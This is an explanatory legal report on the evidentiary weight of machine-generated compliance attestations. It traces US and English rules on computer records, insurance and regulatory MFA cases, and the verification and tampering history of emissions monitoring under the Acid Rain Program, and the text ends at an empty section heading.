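# Whether machine-generated compliance attestations can carry legal and evidentiary weight

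## What a compliance attestation is and what gives it weight

A compliance attestation is a statement, made for others to rely on, that a system or organisation meets a stated requirement. A bank files one with its supervisor each year, a manufacturer signs one when it applies for insurance, and a software firm gives one to a customer who asks how the firm protects data. People used to check the facts and write these statements themselves. Software now does much of the checking, and when it also produces the content of the statement, as it sometimes does, the result is a machine-generated attestation. Courts and regulators must decide whether to accept such an attestation, how far to believe it, and whom to hold responsible if it is false.

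Suppose a company keeps customer files on a cloud service and must use two-factor login (also called multi-factor authentication) on every account, so that users need two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. Each night a program checks every account's login settings against this requirement and outputs one word, "compliant". Such checks are ordinary products. For example, the one described in Amazon Web Services' documentation page *mfa-enabled-for-iam-console-access* returns COMPLIANT if two-factor login is on for every user who has a password for the management console.

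### The record, the conclusion and the certification

The word "compliant" is based on a machine record, meaning data that a device or program recorded before anyone drew a conclusion from it. Here the record is the list of settings that the program read, showing that this account had two-factor login on at two in the morning. The conclusion drawn from those settings is that the company meets the requirement. Certification happens when a person or legal entity (the certifier) vouches for the conclusion to an outsider and becomes answerable for it. The nightly program produces a record and a conclusion, but the company certifies that conclusion only when it sends the word "compliant" to someone under its own name.

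Any one of these layers can fail while the other two are sound. The record, for example, may be incomplete because the program lacks permission to see some accounts, or outdated because the program works from an old copy of the settings. AWS warns that rerunning its check within four hours of the first run has no effect on the results. If the check first runs at 2 a.m. and an administrator turns off two-factor login at 3 a.m., a second run at 4 a.m. will still return COMPLIANT. The statement is then false because its input was stale, even though the program's logic is sound and the officer who signs it may be honest.

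The conclusion can be wrong even when the record is perfect, often because the program tests something narrower than the rule. The AWS check looks only at users with a console password. The root user, which has full control over everything else, has a separate check, described in AWS's *root-account-mfa-enabled*. A COMPLIANT result on the users' check therefore does not cover every account. The legal requirement can be broader still. The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises banks and insurers in the state, and its *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) requires two-factor login for "any individual accessing any information systems" of a company it covers, with lighter duties for small firms. That covers far more than one provider's console, so a single "on" setting shows little about whether a company complies. *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026), a post on the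 legal blog Data Protection Report, explains that the department also wants two-factor login on cloud document platforms and does not count two passwords as two factors. The post advises companies to confirm that they enforce two-factor login consistently on every route into their systems.

A program can also make the opposite error and flag an account without two-factor login that may be lawful. New York lets a company's chief information security officer approve, in writing, a substitute that is at least about as secure, provided that the company reviews it at least once a year. Whether the substitute is good enough is a matter of judgment. Data Protection Report gives the example of one that may be reasonable during the transition just after a company buys another firm, but no longer reasonable the following year. A program can easily look up whether an approval exists, but deciding whether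 the approval still makes sense is much harder.

The certification fails if nobody signs it, if the wrong person signs it, or if the signer certifies the wrong period. New York requires the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign the annual filing, so a year of flawless nightly reports does not count as a filing without their signatures.

Properly signing an attestation whose conclusion is untrue is the more expensive mistake. In March 2022 the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed an application for cyber insurance and an attestation about two-factor login. The insurer, Travelers, later alleged that the application materials described two-factor login as a requirement for email, remote access and servers, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers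 investigated and alleged that ICS used two-factor login only for its firewall, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). It sued in July to cancel the $1 million policy. No court decided whether the allegation was correct, because in August both sides agreed to have the policy declared void from its inception, which left ICS without cover for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). If Travelers was right, there was a true record of two-factor login on the firewall, and the error was in extending that conclusion to the whole company.

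### Kinds of legal effect

The "legal weight" of an attestation consists of at least five properties, and an attestation can have some of them without the others.

A regulator may accept the attestation as a filing. By April 15 each year, every covered company must send NYDFS either a certification that it "materially complied" during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. The acknowledgment must list the sections the company failed to meet and give a timetable for repairs. A certification must rest on data and documentation sufficient to demonstrate compliance, which the company must keep for five years. These documents may include reports and certifications from employees and outside vendors. The nightly reports can therefore serve as supporting documents for the two signatures.

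A regulator's acceptance of a certification shows only that the company filed it. Healthplex, a dental benefits company, certified its compliance on time for several years up to 2021, but NYDFS later treated those certifications as improper, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* describes one of the alleged gaps, a lack of two-factor login on web access to Healthplex's Office 365 email after a migration in 2021, and a phishing attack that reached a mailbox of more than 100,000 messages. Healthplex settled in August 2025, agreeing to a $2 million penalty and an independent audit of its two-factor login.

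An attestation can have three further effects in court. The court may admit it, which means only that the court will consider it. The court may then give it weight, which is how far it moves the court's conclusion. A presumption goes further, because the court takes a fact as true until the other side produces evidence against it. Rule 301 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets the default for federal civil cases, under which the opponent must produce some evidence but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it at the start. A company with a presumption of compliance could thus rest on its certificate until the opponent produced evidence such as a log of an unprotected account. Rule 301 does not itself create such a presumption, so another rule of law has to.

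The remaining effect is liability, which the signature usually creates. ICS lost an insurance policy over its application, although no judge had weighed the document. Conversely, a court can admit an unsigned log for which nobody has taken responsibility. Liability can also arise without a false certificate. In New York, a material failure to comply for any 24-hour period is itself a violation, and the program in the example runs once every 24 hours.

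### What a court asks of the nightly report

Suppose the company must prove in an American federal court that it used two-factor login throughout March. It has the settings log, the word "compliant" recorded for each night, a statement signed by an officer, and perhaps a report from an outside firm. Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable, which is a low bar. The judge may still exclude relevant evidence if, for example, the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Once an item is admitted, the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) decides how much weight to give it, and the opponent can still challenge it.

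Before that the company must authenticate the item, which means producing enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the company claims it is. Authentication does not normally show that the content is true, although one accepted method for machine output is to describe the process behind it and show that the process "produces an accurate result". Even then, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the report genuine. Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace a live witness for this purpose. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that the certificate must set out the signer's qualifications, the process the signer followed and the substance of what the signer would say at trial. Such a certificate attests to how the report was produced, but not that the company obeyed the rule.

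Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, chiefly because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. The federal definition covers only statements by a person, so machine output is treated differently. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, illustrates the distinction with a drug test. If a gas chromatograph, a laboratory instrument that separates a sample into its components, gives a positive result for heroin, that result is not hearsay, but a chemist's affidavit stating the opinion that the sample contained heroin is. In a criminal trial, the chemist has to appear.

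Under that distinction, the settings log counts as instrument output. The word "compliant" is harder to classify. A program produced it, as the chromatograph produced its result, but it expresses the kind of judgment that the chemist's affidavit did, and a person chose the test that the program applied.

The officer's signed statement is a person's, so whether it is hearsay depends on who offers it. It is hearsay if the company offers it to prove its own compliance. If an opponent offers it against the company, the federal rules treat it as an opposing party's statement, which is not hearsay. In the ICS dispute, Travelers could therefore have used the signed application freely, while ICS would have struggled to use it to show that its servers were protected. A company can still use its own statement if it fits the exception for records that a business makes routinely and close to the event,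 from the information of someone with knowledge. The exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the source or method is untrustworthy.

A conclusion that depends on technical knowledge usually comes in through an expert witness. Under Rule 702, the party who calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. An engineer who explains why the program's test matches the legal requirement could satisfy this rule. But the rule is written for witnesses, and a program cannot take an oath or answer questions. A conclusion introduced as machine output alone may therefore avoid the requirements it would have to meet if an engineer testified to it.

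The outside firm's report differs from the other material because it comes from an independent assessor, a person or firm separate from the party assessed that tests a compliance claim and reports on it. The company has the most to gain from a good result, while an assessor has at least some reason to find fault and risks its reputation by missing it. The separation is rarely complete, since the assessed company often pays the bill. The report is still hearsay if it is offered for its truth and its author does not testify, and an opponent cannot treat it as the company's own words unless, for instance, the company adopted it or authorised the firm to speak. But it does provide a second look by someone who can testify about the testing, and NYDFS wanted a second look at Healthplex once it had stopped trusting the company's certifications. Buying the checking software from a vendor does not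 provide the same independent check if the company still chooses which accounts the software examines.

### What a digital signature proves

Software can also sign its own reports, and a signed report looks more trustworthy than an unsigned one. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, and keeps the private key secret but publishes the other. To sign, a program typically computes a short fingerprint of the document (a hash) and transforms it with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that this private key made the signature and that the document hasn't changed since. If someone has changed "non-compliant" to "compliant", the check fails. A specialist company issues a separate electronic certificate that links the key to a name.

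The European Commission's *eSignature FAQ* distinguishes an electronic signature, which belongs to a human being, from an electronic seal, which belongs to a legal entity such as a company. Under European Union law, a court may not reject either one just because it is electronic. A "qualified" seal, which meets the strictest standard, also carries a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. A qualified time stamp adds a presumption that the date and time are accurate.

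All of these presumptions concern the document's history. If the company seals its report every night, it can show that it reported "compliant" on a given date and that nobody has altered the file since. The seal would still verify if the program had overlooked forty accounts. It also doesn't protect against changes made before sealing, and if the company seals the final report but not the settings log, someone can still edit the log. Strictly speaking, the mathematics shows only that someone used the key. Whether that was the named company has to be inferred from how well it guards the key.

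So even a perfectly sealed report leaves open why anyone should trust the machine's conclusion and who is responsible for it. Courts and regulators have been working on both questions since businesses first brought computer printouts to trial in the 1960s. The reason for trust might be test results on cases with known answers, strict control over who can change the program, or an assessor's inspection. The responsible party could be the officer who signed, the company, or the firm that wrote the software. Answering one question does not answer the other. If nobody signs for a well-tested program, an injured customer has no one to hold to the statement. An officer's signature gives the customer someone to sue, but it adds no reason to believe the report if the officer never looked at the program.

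## 1960s to 1999: courts begin to admit computer records

The first computer printouts to reach American courts were mostly account records, which lenders and suppliers offered to prove debts. Judges already applied the shop-book rule to paper accounts. This exception to the ban on hearsay let a merchant prove a debt from ledgers without calling every clerk who had written in them, on the theory that a business that depends on its books will keep them accurately. American judges had to decide whether the same reasoning applied to computer records. English judges first approached computer evidence through cases involving radar sets and laboratory instruments. Parliament then wrote a special rule for computers, which it later abolished.

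### Printouts as business records in America

Murdock Acceptance Corporation financed car dealers by buying their customers' instalment contracts. According to the IT Law Wiki's *King v. State ex rel. Murdock Acceptance Corp*, Murdock bought six contracts from a dealer who then went bankrupt, and a co-signer gave Murdock a note secured by a deed on the co-signer's parents' property. King, a notary, certified that the parents had acknowledged the deed. When the co-signer defaulted, Murdock tried to foreclose, and the parents went to court on the ground that King's certificate was false. Murdock then sued King and offered computer printouts of its accounts to help prove its loss.

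In 1969 the Supreme Court of Mississippi accepted computer printouts as evidence and set three conditions for admitting such records. The computing equipment had to be of a recognised standard type, and the entries had to have been made in the regular course of business, at or near the time of the event they recorded. A witness also had to satisfy the court that the record was trustworthy, given the sources of its information and how and when it was prepared.

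Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in January 1975 and kept the business-records exception as Rule 803(6). U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-595* (1975) first worded the rule to cover a "data compilation, in any form", which plainly included computer files. The tests of routine, timing, knowledge and trustworthiness were the same as today's. The party offering a record had to call its custodian or another qualified witness to show that the record was routine, but the rule did not mention whether the computer worked.

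Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by showing that the process behind it gives accurate results. *Process or System*, a section of a legal reference work, quotes the drafters' note, which gives X-rays as the familiar example, and adds that the party may need an expert to establish accuracy. A judge can also accept a process as accurate without proof by taking "judicial notice" of it, which the note reprinted in Justia's *Rule 902* leaves open. But showing that a process is accurate was only one of the rule's ten illustrations of how to authenticate evidence. A company could instead call an employee who recognised the printout, without having to prove that the system was accurate.

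In practice, courts mostly relied on the business-records test to decide whether to admit computer records. *Computer Data and Reliability* (Peritz, 1986) found that some courts had asked for fuller proof about the computer before 1975, but all of them later accepted the ordinary test and left it to the objecting party to argue that the record was unreliable. In *United States v. Vela* (1982), for example, the defendant objected to telephone bills because nobody had shown that the phone company's computers were in working order. The appeals court answered that the rule did not require more authentication than the company practised in its own business.

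Peritz, who had worked as a programmer before teaching law, thought this unfair to the objector. A reader can see individual entries and crossings-out in a ledger, but a printout is an extract assembled by a program from many files, and someone can change the program or the data without leaving a trace. At Equity Funding, a financial company that collapsed in the 1970s, staff used the computer to generate false reports and hide a fraud. Peritz wanted every party that offered computer records to follow the federal *Manual for Complex Litigation*, which recommended fuller proof and more disclosure in advance. A system's owner has the staff and documentation to prove reliability more easily than an outsider could disprove it. His proposal did not become general practice.

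### From radar film to section 69

The English cases began with *The Statute of Liberty* (1968), which concerned a collision between ships in the Thames estuary. A shore radar station had recorded the ships' echoes on film with no operator watching, and one side objected that the film was hearsay. The judge admitted it as "real evidence", which a court can examine for itself, like a photograph. *R v Wood* (1982) extended the idea to computer calculations. Chemists had used a computer to work out the composition of metal that the prosecution said was stolen. The Court of Appeal treated the printout as real evidence because the computer had served as a calculating tool and the people who programmed and used it had testified.

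But in *R v Pettigrew* (1980), decided between those cases, the same court excluded a list of banknote numbers that a machine had recorded automatically. The statute on business records required a person with knowledge of the information, and nobody had known the numbers. According to the Law Gazette, the decision started the discussions that led to section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

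Section 69 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of any fact stated in it unless the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault was not one that affected the document's accuracy. It could prove both with a certificate signed by someone in a responsible position in relation to the computer's operation, who needed to speak only to the best of their knowledge and belief. Knowingly signing a false certificate was an offence. In this report's terms, the certificate was a compliance attestation about the machine itself, made by a named person.

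The Court of Appeal enforced the requirement in *Regina v Cochrane* (1992). The prosecution relied on cash-machine records, but the machine had checked each customer's PIN against a number held on the bank's central computer, and nobody explained in court how that computer worked. The court allowed the appeal.

Six months later the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in *Regina -v- Shephard* (1992, reported in 1993) who could give the explanation. Police had found £78.36 worth of Marks & Spencer goods in the defendant's car, including a £12.57 joint of beef and five items of clothing, and she had no receipt. She said she had paid at the St Albans branch. A store detective checked the branch's till rolls for that day and found none of the clothing codes, no food item at £12.57 and no group of prices matching the rest, and the jury convicted her.

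Lord Griffiths held that section 69 applied to every computer document, hearsay or not, and that a court could not presume that the computer worked. The prosecution had to bring evidence that it did, but did not need an expert. The detective could not have signed a certificate, because she had no responsibility for the computer, but she could testify because she knew what the tills were supposed to do, had heard of no trouble with them, and was available for cross-examination.

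In a January 1993 letter reproduced by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), forensic computer examiner Michael Turner objected that this witness claimed no technical understanding. His objection is sound on the facts. The fault that would have cleared the defendant was a sale that the till failed to print, and a roll with a sale missing can look normal. A gap in the customer numbers might have exposed the fault, since the central computer fed a customer number on to each roll, but the speech mentions no check for gaps.

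### The case for repeal

*Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed abolishing section 69. The Commission confirmed the recommendation in 1997, partly because of the time it took to comply with the section. In one five-week trial, the parties spent between 15 and 20 hours satisfying section 69 because the computers turned out to be linked to others in four English towns or cities and one in Oklahoma. As networks spread, fewer people could honestly certify everything a document had passed through. Someone who had only received a document might know nothing about the sender's computer, although the opposing party might know a great deal about it.

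The Commission also found section 69 illogical because it kept out a printout but not the opinion of an expert who had relied on that printout. In *McKeown v DPP*, a lower court threw out a breath-test result because the machine's clock was wrong, although the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. The Lords reversed that decision in February 1997 (*Computer evidence not vitiated by faulty clock*, The Independent, 1997), so this complaint had lost its force before the final report. The Commission also thought section 69 missed the main danger, which was people typing in wrong data. It quoted the legal scholar Colin Tapper, who wrote that most computer error is "either immediately detectable" or comes from the data entered.

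Scotland, Canada and the United States managed without a special rule for computer records. The Commission therefore wanted courts to admit these records and consider specific doubts when deciding how much weight to give each one. It feared that defence lawyers would otherwise raise "smoke-screens" about the fallibility of computers in general.

In place of section 69, the Commission relied on an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were in working order at the time in question unless there was evidence to the contrary. Courts had applied it to speedometers, traffic lights and breath-test machines. One leading textbook limited the presumption to instruments commonly known to work more often than not. The Commission preferred another textbook's version, which had no such limit, and saw no reason to exclude computers.

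Large institutions that prosecuted or supplied records agreed. The Post Office (1995) told the Commission that section 69 was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The government accepted all the Commission's recommendations in December 1998, according to Hansard, and Parliament repealed section 69 the next year, with effect from 2000. Under the new position, according to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, courts presume that the computer worked, but if there is evidence that it may not have, the party offering the record must prove that it did. A prosecutor must prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The Post Office later benefited from the presumption when it prosecuted its own branch managers.

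### Which errors the presumption misses

The complaints about cost and innocent recipients were fair, but the claim about where errors come from was much weaker. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, traced Tapper's sentence to its source and found that Tapper was criticising a different statute, on civil evidence. He thought it too lax because it admitted computer records without anyone who could vouch for the information typed in. Even if the sentence is true, it describes errors in general. Staff notice and fix the obvious ones, so the errors that reach court are disproportionately hidden ones.

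If a till stops working or prints gibberish, everyone can see the fault, and courts need no rule of evidence to catch it. If a cashier keys in the wrong price, the roll is wrong even though the till is working properly, so neither section 69 nor the presumption helps. The difficult case is a program that loses a sale only under a rare combination of events, such as when a cashier cancels an item just as the central computer sends an update. Staff have every reason to say that such a till works, because it records thousands of sales correctly each day.

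A good average can also mislead about the disputed case. Suppose that a till loses one sale in 10,000 and that one shopper in 10,000 steals. The till is right 99.99% of the time. Yet if the store checked every shopper's bag against the rolls, about half of those carrying unrecorded goods would have paid for them. (These numbers are invented. Other evidence of theft would change the odds, and so would a better till.)

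Speedometers are a poor guide to how software fails. A worn speedometer tends to drift, and testing it at one speed gives some indication of its accuracy at nearby speeds. Software doesn't wear out, and a program that handles one sequence of keystrokes correctly may fail on a slightly different one. Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the Law Commission went wrong by reasoning from basic breath-testing devices. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues conclude in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69 nor the presumption that replaced it reflects how software-based systems behave. Large programs nearly always contain faults, so an honest engineer can estimate how often one will fail but can rarely certify without qualification that it was "operating properly".

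The Law Commission considered the defendant who has no access to the computer. It answered that the defence could apply for disclosure, and that the judge could exclude evidence if admitting it would be unfair. These remedies work best for a defendant who already knows what to ask for. In a footnote on *Cochrane*, the Commission conceded that if the prosecution does not know how a system works, the defence may find it impossible to learn.

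### One till roll under three rules

The practical difference shows up if the Shephard till rolls are offered under each set of rules. (American states try most shoplifting cases, but many have rules modelled on the federal ones.)

| | Federal rules of 1975 | England under section 69 | England after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prosecution must show | The store routinely recorded every sale, so a missing entry suggests that there was no sale | The tills and central computer worked properly and nobody misused them; also the hearsay conditions, where they apply | Only the hearsay conditions, where they apply, unless there is evidence of a fault |
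| Who can show it | The custodian of the rolls or another qualified witness | A responsible person by certificate, or anyone familiar with the system by live testimony | Nobody need vouch for the computer at first |
| What the defendant can demand | Cross-examination of that witness; a chance to show that the rolls are untrustworthy; a subpoena for the store's data | Proof of proper working; she can ask the judge to require a live witness instead of a certificate | Disclosure, exclusion for unfairness and, once she has evidence of a fault, proof that the system worked |

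The store detective could probably have got the rolls admitted under any of the three sets of rules, and the jury would probably have convicted. The rules differ in how they help a defendant who suspects a fault in the computer but cannot identify it. Under section 69, she could question someone about the computer, even if that person knew little. Under the American rules she could also question a witness, who needed to know only how the store kept its records. After the repeal, nobody had certified that the computer was working properly, and she had to find some evidence of a fault before anyone had to show that it was.

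By 1999, courts on both sides of the Atlantic generally treated a machine that kept records routinely as at least as reliable as a clerk, and expected its faults to be noticeable. Lord Hoffmann had said in the *McKeown* appeal that one "needs no expertise in electronics" to tell whether a computer works. The comparison with clerks was reasonable for copying and arithmetic, where machines make far fewer mistakes. But clerks tend to make mistakes that differ from one another's, and a colleague may catch them, while a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every branch that runs it. The expectation that faults would be noticeable was much less justified, since it was based on ledgers and simple instruments.

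Most of these records also left people to draw the conclusion. A till roll, for example, listed sales, and a jury decided whether the shopper had stolen. A breath-test machine's printout came closer to proving guilt, because it gave the amount of alcohol in the driver's breath, and driving with more than a set amount was itself the offence.

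## 1990 to 2002: emissions monitors whose readings decide compliance

American air regulators required the owners of emissions monitors to keep proving that the machines worked, in the same decade that English law came to presume that computers work. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and created the Acid Rain Program, which limits the sulphur dioxide (SO2) and nitrogen oxides that power plants emit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the programme's monitoring rule in January 1993 (EPA 1996), and the first plants began collecting data under it two years later.

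Under the SO2 programme, each allowance lets a plant emit one ton, and owners can buy, sell or save allowances, as the EPA Office of Inspector General explains in *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019). At the end of the year, a plant must hold an allowance for every ton it emitted. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, three EPA officials, explain in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006) that an owner who falls short must pay a penalty and make up the missing tons the following year. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 a ton in 1990 and tied it to inflation. In 2004, the owners of four generating units owed about $1.4 million for 465 excess tons. Allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500 at that year's top auction price.

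The tons are measured by a continuous emission monitoring system in the smokestack. One instrument measures the concentration of SO2 in parts per million (ppm), another measures the flow of gas, and software combines the two into a mass for each hour. The yearly total, a machine record, determines almost by itself whether the owner has complied. If it comes to 10,000 tons and the owner holds 9,990 allowances, the owner owes the penalty on ten tons. EPA wanted to limit disputes because ordinary court cases would have delayed the year-end accounting and unsettled the allowance market. An owner who disputes the result must appeal within the agency before going to court.

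### How a monitor earns trust

A new monitor must pass tests before its readings count. Once it has passed and EPA has a complete application, the monitor is provisionally certified for up to 120 days, under a rule that the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a copy of the technical rules, describes the tests, most of which recur for as long as the monitor is in use.

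Every day the operator feeds the monitor bottled gas of two known concentrations and compares the readings with the labels. Every quarter the operator repeats this with three concentrations, three times each, and the average reading for each gas must normally fall within 5% of the labelled value. Both checks depend on the labels being accurate. In 2009 EPA's Inspector General found that the agency had no reasonable assurance that they were, and EPA then set up a programme to check the gases.

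Bottled gas is cleaner and better mixed than what comes up a stack, so once or twice a year the plant also needs a relative accuracy test audit. A team of testers brings its own instruments and measures the stack gas by an EPA-approved reference method while the plant's monitor is running. The testers then calculate:

Relative accuracy = (|mean difference| + confidence coefficient) ÷ mean reference value × 100%

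The difference in each run is the reference value minus the monitor's value. The confidence coefficient is a margin for scatter, which stops a monitor from passing just because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. It equals t × s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and t comes from a statistical table (2.306 for nine runs).

Suppose the reference measurements average 200 ppm over nine runs, the monitor reads 6 ppm too low on average, and the standard deviation is 5 ppm. The confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 5 ÷ 3, or 3.8 ppm, and the relative accuracy is (6 + 3.8) ÷ 200, or 4.9%. The maximum allowed is 10.0%, and a monitor that achieves 7.5% or less can be tested once a year instead of twice.

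This monitor passes, but it still reads low, so its owner uses fewer allowances. A second test checks for this bias. If the average shortfall is larger than the confidence coefficient, the owner must multiply later readings by a bias adjustment factor. Here the shortfall is 6 and the coefficient is 3.8, so the factor is 1 + 6 ÷ 194, or 1.031, where 194 is the monitor's own average. A plant that would have reported 10,000 tons over the following year now reports 10,310. The owner of a monitor that reads high can't adjust its readings down, but has good reason to repair it.

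The correction applies only from the hour after the test, so it does not account for tons that the monitor missed earlier. A noisy monitor may also not trigger it. With a standard deviation of 12 ppm instead of 5, the confidence coefficient would be 9.2 and the relative accuracy 7.6%. The monitor would pass both tests, and its owner would not have to adjust its readings for the same 6 ppm shortfall. The accuracy test is also looser for plants with cleaner stacks. Where the reference measurements average 250 ppm or less, a monitor that exceeds the 10% limit can still pass if its average is within 15 ppm of the reference. At 50 ppm, that would allow an error of 30%, although the bias test still applies.

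### The price of a missing reading

An operator who expected a week of high emissions might prefer a broken monitor to an accurate one. The rules therefore require a number for every hour in which the plant burns fuel. When there is no valid reading, the owner must supply a substitute under *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For SO2, the eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* bases the substitute on how reliable the monitor has been.

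| Share of past operating hours with valid data | What the owner reports for each missing hour |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | For gaps of up to 24 hours, the average of the hours just before and just after. For longer gaps, that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to just under 95% | For gaps of up to 8 hours, the same average. For longer gaps, that average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
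| 80% to just under 90% | The highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | The maximum potential concentration, usually calculated from the highest-sulphur fuel the plant burns |

The last row can be very expensive for a plant with scrubbers, which remove most of the SO2 before it reaches the stack. The plant may report a lower figure only if it can show that the scrubbers were working. According to EPA (2022), a failed or overdue accuracy audit has the same consequence as a breakdown, because the monitor's readings do not count again until it passes an audit.

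Under the Acid Rain Program, the party that controls the machine bears the consequences when it cannot support a reading. Peritz had wanted the owners of computer systems to carry a similar burden in court, but the English presumption relieved them of it.

### The person who signs

The programme still needs a human certifier. Under eCFR's *§ 72.21 Submissions*, EPA may not accept or act on a submission unless the plant's designated representative has signed and certified it. The representative certifies "under penalty of law" to having "personally examined" the submission and being familiar with its contents. After asking the people primarily responsible for obtaining the information, the representative also certifies that it is "to the best of my knowledge and belief true, accurate, and complete". The representative must also acknowledge significant penalties for false statements and omissions,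 "including the possibility of fine or imprisonment". Schakenbach and colleagues put the civil penalty at up to $32,500 per day for each violation in 2006, and the Act also provides criminal penalties.

Under section 69 in England, signers also spoke only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the American wording adds a duty to examine and inquire. In practice the inquiry matters more than the examination. A quarter contains about 2,200 hours, each with several measurements, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether an instrument was reading 3% low. The numbers are credible because of the accuracy audit, and the representative who signs can be held responsible for them. The representative can let an agent file electronically, but must first agree that the agent's filing "shall be deemed to be an electronic submission by me", in the text FindLaw reproduces.

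### When other evidence can prove a violation

Many other air-pollution standards relied on an occasional reference test of the stack. In *United States v. Kaiser Steel Corp.*, a federal trial court in California held that EPA could prove a violation of one such regulation only with the reference test, according to *The Clean Air Act's Credible Evidence Rule*, an article in the *Vermont Law Review*. On that reasoning, EPA could not prove a violation with readings from a plant's own monitor, even if they showed excessive emissions for months.

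In February 1997, EPA changed its rules so that any credible data could show whether a plant was violating a standard, including continuous monitoring, engineering analyses and witness testimony (EPA, *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized*, 1997). The rule also covers the compliance certifications that plants file under the Clean Air Act (EPA, *Technical Amendments to Credible Evidence Revisions*, 1998). Monitor readings could therefore count as evidence even under standards that did not make them decisive.

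A plant owner could object that this makes a limit stricter without amending it. A plant that meets the limit during a test lasting a few hours may well exceed it at some point in the year's 8,760 hours. *EPA Issues Credible Evidence Air Rule* (Johnson, 1997) quotes EPA's reply that each standard, not the new rule, determines what a plant must do. But the agency also maintained that a standard requires continuous compliance unless its text provides otherwise. The objection still has some merit for standards that regulators wrote with occasional tests in mind.

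### Accuracy, completeness and tampering

The acid rain monitors performed well from the start. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) reports that monitors passed 98.1% of accuracy audits in the first eighteen months, and that plants used substitute data for less than 3% of hourly records in the spring of 1996. Between 2015 and 2019, that share was 0.6% across all the instruments that EPA (2021) examined, and 0.9% for SO2 concentration. A separate analysis by EPA (2021) found that the median SO2 monitor gave valid data in 99.8% of operating hours in 2020.

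The median relative accuracy for SO2 was 3.5% in 2021, slightly worse than 3.0% in 2017 but well within the limit. These medians leave out tests that monitors passed under the looser standard for low concentrations. Plants used the looser standards more often between 2010 and 2021, according to EPA's *Monitoring Insights*, although the average differences were far smaller than the rules allow.

The Inspector General's auditors recalculated the results of 887 accuracy audits, 2,231 quarterly checks and 231,132 daily checks at 77 randomly chosen generating units. Every reported pass or failure matched the underlying data. That is strong evidence against arithmetic errors and false labels, but the plants had also supplied the underlying data. On-site audits let inspectors examine the instrument itself, but such audits were rare. EPA audited only 16 of more than 1,000 facilities on site between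 2016 and June 2018, and nine of the ten state agencies the auditors contacted were doing no on-site audits.

The accuracy audit is a better safeguard, but the plant arranges it and knows when the testers are coming. A dishonest operator could make the monitor accurate only during the audit, much as Volkswagen later sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Schakenbach and colleagues counted nine enforcement cases about monitoring and no criminal penalties in roughly the first ten years. With so few inspections, the low count could mean that nearly all plants were honest or that some cheating went unnoticed.

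One later case led to criminal convictions. Berkshire Power was a 252-megawatt gas-fired plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, according to Power Magazine's *Air Emissions Tampering Leads to Felony Charges at Power Plant*. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts reported that a technician tampered with the plant's monitoring system from 2008 to March 2011 at the direction of senior managers. Prosecutors said the companies altered an oxygen monitor to save money, delay repairs and hide emissions above hourly limits, according to the Associated Press' *Agawam power plant officials plead guilty in emissions case*. The blog *This Month in Corruption* (2017), relaying the prosecutors' account, identifies the pollutant as nitrogen oxides, so the case concerned the plant's permit and not SO2 allowances.

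Tampering with an oxygen monitor can lower a plant's reported nitrogen oxides emissions. Extra air dilutes exhaust gas, so emissions software typically scales up the measured nitrogen oxides according to how much oxygen is present. If someone changes a true oxygen reading of 15% to 14%, the calculated emission rate falls by about a seventh, even though the nitrogen oxides instrument is working perfectly. Software that checks only the format and arithmetic of the plant's report would not detect the change.

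The plant's owner and its management company pleaded guilty to felony charges in May 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. They agreed to pay $8.5 million, according to the Associated Press. The operations and maintenance manager received 30 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced*), and the technician received a year's probation.

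### Why the readings could decide

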